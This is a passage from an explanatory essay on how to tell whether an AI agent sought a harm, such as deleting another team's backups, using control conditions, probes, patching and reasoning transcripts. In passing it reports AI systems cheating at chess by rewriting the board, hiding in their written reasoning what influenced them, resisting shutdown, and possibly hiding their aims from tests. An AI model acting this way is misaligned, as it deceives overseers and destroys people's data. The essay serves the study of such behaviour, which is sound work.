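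The 12% is an estimate. If it comes from 6 successes in 50 control runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 4.5%, and the probability of 50 failures would then be about 10%. A direct comparison allows for this uncertainty. If the agent were equally likely to succeed with the dummy file and with the copy, all six successes in the 100 runs would fall among the control runs about 1.3% of the time. This is still good evidence of a difference, but much weaker than a probability of 0.2% would be.

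Fifty runs without a deletion also don't show that the agent never deletes the copy. At 95% confidence, the true deletion rate could be as high as about 5.8%, because an agent with that rate would still go 50 runs without a deletion 5% of the time. Over 1,000 similar jobs, that rate would mean about 58 deletions.

The assumption of equal effort is weaker than the arithmetic. The administrator told the agent to delete the dummy file, but nobody told it to delete the copy. Everitt and colleagues found that encouragement alone changed how well a model built towers, so an agent may well work harder on an assigned task than on a side goal. If weaker motivation reduced its success rate from 12% to 3%, it would have a 22% chance of failing 50 times in a row, and the administrator's estimate would fall only to about 9%.

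He could reduce the problem by using a control goal that, like the loss, nobody assigns to the agent. For example, he could slow the agent's job with a harmless file on the archive machine, mention this in a log, and see whether the agent gets past the obstacles to remove the file. The agent's wish for a faster job may still differ in strength from any wish for the loss, but neither would come from an instruction.

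Trained refusal can also confound the comparison. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so an agent may refuse when a file is labelled as another team's only backup but not when it is a dummy file. The 50 failures would then show that refusal training works when the harm is obvious, but not why the agent acted as it did in the original episode, when it saw no explicit mention of the harm.

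Refusal can also distort the control. The agent may decline to delete the dummy file because using somebody else's script to delete a file on another machine looks like hacking, and the administrator may conclude that the agent lacks the skill. He can check the log for refusals. He can also give the dummy file an equally alarming name and provide its owner's written permission to delete it. If the agent then deletes the file, he learns that an alarming name alone does not stop the agent.

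### Reading plans inside a network

Evidence from inside the system could help where these comparisons fail, because it doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds. Researchers usually start with a *probe*, a small program trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the activity of the language model that navigated their grids. Given that activity and a square's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network got about 70% of squares right, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler linear probe got only 39.1% on those grids. The resulting maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

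The team also used a second kind of probe to decode the model's plans. It correctly predicted the next move 66.5% of the time from activity recorded just after the model finished reasoning, but only 41.5% of the time from activity recorded before the reasoning. Guessing would give 25%. The probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. A powerful probe might be solving the maze itself instead of reading a plan, so the team tried probes of three sizes. The largest was not consistently the best, which makes that explanation less likely.

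But the network may not use the information a probe finds. A server agent might register who owns a folder because it read the folder's label, but choose what to delete by size alone. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) both rely on interventions to show that behaviour depends on the information.

Arghal and colleagues tried such an intervention, called *patching*. They paired grids that required different moves and copied the model's internal activity from its run on one grid into its run on the other. Replacing the activity in a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing it in all layers at once did change the move, but that is close to showing the model the other grid, so it reveals little about the decoded map in particular.

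The 456 failures are another null result. They could mean that the model doesn't use the map, or that it stores the map in several layers and can rely on the others when one changes. The team favours the second reading. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid (82.5% against about 87%). The team attributes this to reducing a blurry map to a single best guess. For now, the maps are consistent with goal-directed planning but don't prove it.

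Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) report stronger causal evidence from a code-writing model in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B a list of small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. Before the model began a task, they found signs of it in 122 *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier text. They fed these heads' output into a separate run of the same model, which then described the upcoming task in words. The descriptions matched what the model did next about 60% of the time when the output came from the end of the previous line, and over 90% when it came from three tokens before the task began.

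When the researchers transplanted the same signal into a program in another language, the model carried out the transplanted task in about 87% of cases, using different code. The signal therefore affected what the model did. They also changed which task description a wider set of 250 heads could read, and the model switched to the new task about 94% of the time. Making the same change to 250 randomly chosen heads had this effect once in 512 attempts.

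The team found that preventing the 122 heads from reading the task left the model's performance largely intact, while doing the same to the 250 heads reduced it sharply. A researcher who had stopped at 122 might have taken the null result to mean that those heads played no part, when other heads were doing the same work. The team also took its definition of a goal partly from Bratman, but notes that models of this size do not reliably persist past planted obstacles. So a network can contain a goal that demonstrably steers its next action and still fail a test of adaptive pursuit.

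That doesn't yet give the administrator a detector for unwanted goals. The prompts listed the tasks, but when the model had to infer the rule, in 39 kinds of word puzzle, the method's description was right only 36% of the time on average. The method also mostly reveals what a model is about to do. A description such as "deleting the backup folder" would only repeat the log, and the administrator needs to know why the agent is deleting it. He would learn more by altering the agent's internal record of whether the other team's data is lost, which would be a guaranteed-outcome test run on the agent's internal state.

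Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a probe given only the raw weights could not tell which task a network had learned. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But they tested one kind of probe on very simple networks, and we don't know how likely it was to detect goals if they were encoded. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead looked at activity within a single large network, where the same components keep the same role from run to run.

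### Does stated reasoning fill the gap?

The reasoning that many models write before they act can omit what influenced them, so it is an unreliable way to learn their motives, though it looks much easier than testing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning acknowledged the hint only 20% to 30% of the time. In the email case, too, the motive with the largest effect on Kimi K2.5 was not the one it cited most.

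Suppose a server agent that wants the loss admits this in 25% of its reasoning transcripts, and an indifferent agent never does. An admission would then be very strong evidence that the agent wants the loss, but a transcript that mentions only disk space would lower the administrator's estimate of that probability from 30% to only 24%.

Asking the model what it would do is no substitute either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model answering a short hypothetical question is in a very different position from an agent at work. In their example, the question states that the company will replace the model tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to find the same fact in an email, among fire-safety rules and colleagues' messages about lunch. The server agent might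 truthfully say that it would never destroy another team's only backups, then do so without noticing.

A model's written reasoning is still a good source of hypotheses. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on how to tell whether a model's behaviour comes from bad intent, starts each investigation by reading the reasoning, then tests the resulting hypotheses by changing the environment. Because nobody knows the true motive, its standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

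### Controls before accusations

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI think that many claims about AI systems' motives have skipped these steps. They compare research on scheming with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Enthusiastic researchers collected examples like this without working out how often they would occur by chance.

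The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all his chimpanzee's sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. He also proposed that the animals had learned to keep signing until they got food or tickling. The chimpanzee's 16-sign "sentence" was mostly a repeated request for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming, which they say rely on striking anecdotes and have no control condition or stated alternative. One study of models that cheat at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though they could have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 did cheat, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They also suggest retelling alarming scenarios with harmless content. A model that is inconsistent about whether to finish its task or allow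 a shutdown might be just as inconsistent if told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better. If so, conflicting instructions would explain the result without the model having any wish to survive.

Their criticism covers research up to mid-2025, much of which relied on contrived stories. Nobody could dismiss the break-in at Hugging Face a year later as role-play, but investigators still had to work out the motive.

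Critics worry instead that proof of intent may come too late, or never. They argue that if scheming could be catastrophic, developers should accept weaker evidence of it and act early. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the importance of a risk should not change how anyone reads the evidence, because letting it do so leads to groupthink and damages the field's credibility. They also argue that a model that can do harm but has no inclination to is a lesser risk, since people can tell it what to do.

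The first reply is right about what the administrator should believe, but the critics are mainly concerned with what he should do. Suppose that keeping the agent off the archive machine takes him 1 unit of work, while leaving a seeker with access would create 20. Restricting the agent is worthwhile if the chance that it is a seeker exceeds 5%. After one null result from the weak agent, the chance is still 28%, so he should restrict it, without claiming that it sought the loss. Controls make his estimate more accurate, but he also has to compare the work each choice would create to decide whether to restrict the agent.

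The second reply holds only if the model follows its instructions, and some models in the shutdown tests did not. An agent whose only goal is space can also destroy the next team's backups as thoroughly as a seeker would. Aditya and Gerson point out that a confused model and a scheming one both need a response, but very different fixes. Clearer instructions or a protected folder may be enough for the agent whose only goal was space, while a seeker may look for a way around both.

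It would be a mistake to require proof of intent before correcting a system, especially since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can never prove intent. But it is reasonable to require evidence before choosing a remedy that works only if the diagnosis is correct, or before telling the public that a model schemes.

### Sought, incidental or undetermined

A verdict should name the outcome, give the results and identify the explanations they make unlikely. If the three tests with the two folders pointed to a seeker, the administrator could write:

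The agent sought the harm. It chose the backups over equally convenient caches in 20 of 20 runs, and in 19 of 20 after we renamed them. When the data was already lost, it chose them in 9 of 20. A habit or a need for space would not produce this pattern.

Calling a harm "sought" doesn't imply malice. Summerfield and colleagues recommend the same restraint with words such as "deception", which requires evidence that a system privately represents the truth while misleading somebody.

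"Incidental" needs more support than a null result. The agent must have been able to pursue the loss and have had the chance, and the loss must have made no visible difference:

> As far as we can tell from these tests, the harm was incidental. The agent reached the dummy file in 43 of 50 runs and touched the second copy in none of 50. It chose backups and caches about equally often, whether or not the data was already lost. We cannot rule out that the agent recognised the tests and hid its aim.

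Every other result is "undetermined", including a null result from an agent that failed the positive control. This label is more useful when it comes with a reason. *Model Incrimination* gives an example from its study of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that took shortcuts in its work. The researchers looked for signs that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes. They treated the absence of such signs as evidence that it did not believe this, but other possible explanations limited their confidence.

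Investigators also tend to overstate an innocent explanation. In a discussion of a related post, also called *Why Did My Model Do That?*, one of the researchers regretted wording a conclusion about o3 too strongly. The researcher said that confusion about what the user wanted was "consistent with all the evidence presented so far, but far from conclusive".

For the weak server agent, the administrator could write:

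> We have not determined whether the harm was incidental. The agent left the second copy alone in 10 runs, but it also failed to reach a dummy file behind the same obstacles in 9 of 10 runs. We will give the agent the archive machine's address and repeat both tests. Until then, the agent has no access to other teams' files.
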